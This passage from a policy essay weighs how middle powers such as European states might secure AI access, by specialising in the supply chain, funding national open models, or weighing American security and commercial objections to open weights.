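### Specialising in part of the supply chain

A country could also give up on owning a model and instead make itself hard to replace in another part of the AI supply chain. Chatham House recommends that countries concentrate on one or two specialities, such as advanced components or energy for data centres, and trade them for long-term access to models. This approach uses strengths that middle powers already have, and it would continue to earn money even if no crisis came.

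Specialising, however, requires governments to guess which specialities will matter in the 2030s and to keep them. Britain let Google buy DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, which Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss. Even a very strong position may bring little bargaining power, as the Dutch have found with ASML. A speciality also cannot replace a model if access is cut off. The Netherlands could respond by withholding ASML's machines, but its hospitals and ministries would still need a model to use in the meantime.

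### The case for building national models anyway

*Against Comparative Advantage* starts from the South Korean steelmaker POSCO. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea to focus on machinery instead of steel, because the country had no iron ore and was next door to Japan's far more efficient producers. By 1981 the bank was calling POSCO the most efficient steel producer in the world. *Against Comparative Advantage* concludes that a country can create an advantage by investing in it, and that economists who tell middle powers to stick to what they do well may be repeating the bank's mistake.

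The post proposes that each country set up a state-backed laboratory to improve on the best open models rather than race the American laboratories. Imports would remain the priority. Local companies could add private data to the national model, and the armed forces could build on it without sending secrets abroad. If these models came close enough to the frontier, American companies would have to offer better terms.

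Steel is an encouraging comparison, but unlike a frontier model, a steel mill or an airliner can earn money for decades. POSCO also built its first mill with Japanese money and technical help. Its success shows how much a follower can achieve while the leader cooperates, and Leicht expects such cooperation to end.

European companies made a more commercial case in October 2026, after several EU leaders said that Europe should concentrate on applications built on foreign models. Mensch replied that Europe would get "leftovers". Constantin's *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (2026) reports his warning that Europe already pays American cloud and software companies more than 260 billion euros a year. The owner of a closed model can set its price, restrict its uses and retire old versions. Jarek Kutylowski, chief executive of the German translation company DeepL,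 said that software companies now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries. That money goes to the United States unless Europe has its own models.

Both men would benefit from the policy they recommend, though that does not make them wrong about dependence. The trade argument is weaker, because an imported model can be worth more to a European company than it costs, and a European laboratory would also spend much of its income on American chips. Ursula von der Leyen thinks most of the gains come from using frontier AI.

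European laboratories also have to compete with free Chinese models. The German search engine Ecosia stopped using Mistral's models because they did not meet its needs. *CEO Mistral* (2026), in the Greek business publication Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports its chief executive as saying that switching to Chinese models halved its costs and improved overall performance. Germany nevertheless announced in November that it would help create at least three European frontier laboratories by 2030. A search engine has little reason to pay extra for a supplier it trusts, though a government may reasonably do so.

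### The American objection to an open follower

Washington would probably object that a good European open-weight model spread dangerous capabilities and undercut American companies. AISI's account of the risk supports the security objection, because a developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw the model, monitor its users or restore safeguards that somebody has removed. Safeguards may also be weak from the start. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

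Defenders of open models reply that the hacking capability is already spreading. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* reads a June 2026 warning from the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. If so, a European model no better than the Chinese ones would add little danger, but also little capability, since any country can download the Chinese models. A clearly better model would be more useful as a fallback but would leave defenders less time to prepare.

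A coalition could avoid most of the security problem by sharing the weights only with trusted governments, but it would lose the wide adoption that makes open models attractive. The commercial objection would remain, though American companies disagree about it. Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta signed a statement in July supporting open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to their attackers'. The same week, OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case about Chinese open models in Washington.

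### When Leicht would support the full project

Leicht does not currently recommend the $500 billion project. He told 80,000 Hours that he would change his mind if governments developed a real will to build it and the access strategy failed. He would consider the strategy to have failed if Washington rejected the trade of data centres for access, blocked such deals, or restricted chips even for data centres in allied countries.

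The last of these signs would prove the project necessary, but too late, because the project would by then be nearly impossible. If the United States blocked chip sales to ordinary data centres in allied countries, it would certainly block the sale of 3 million chips to a rival laboratory. A government that wanted to keep the option open would have to act on an earlier sign, such as Washington blocking an access deal while Nvidia was still free to sell chips.
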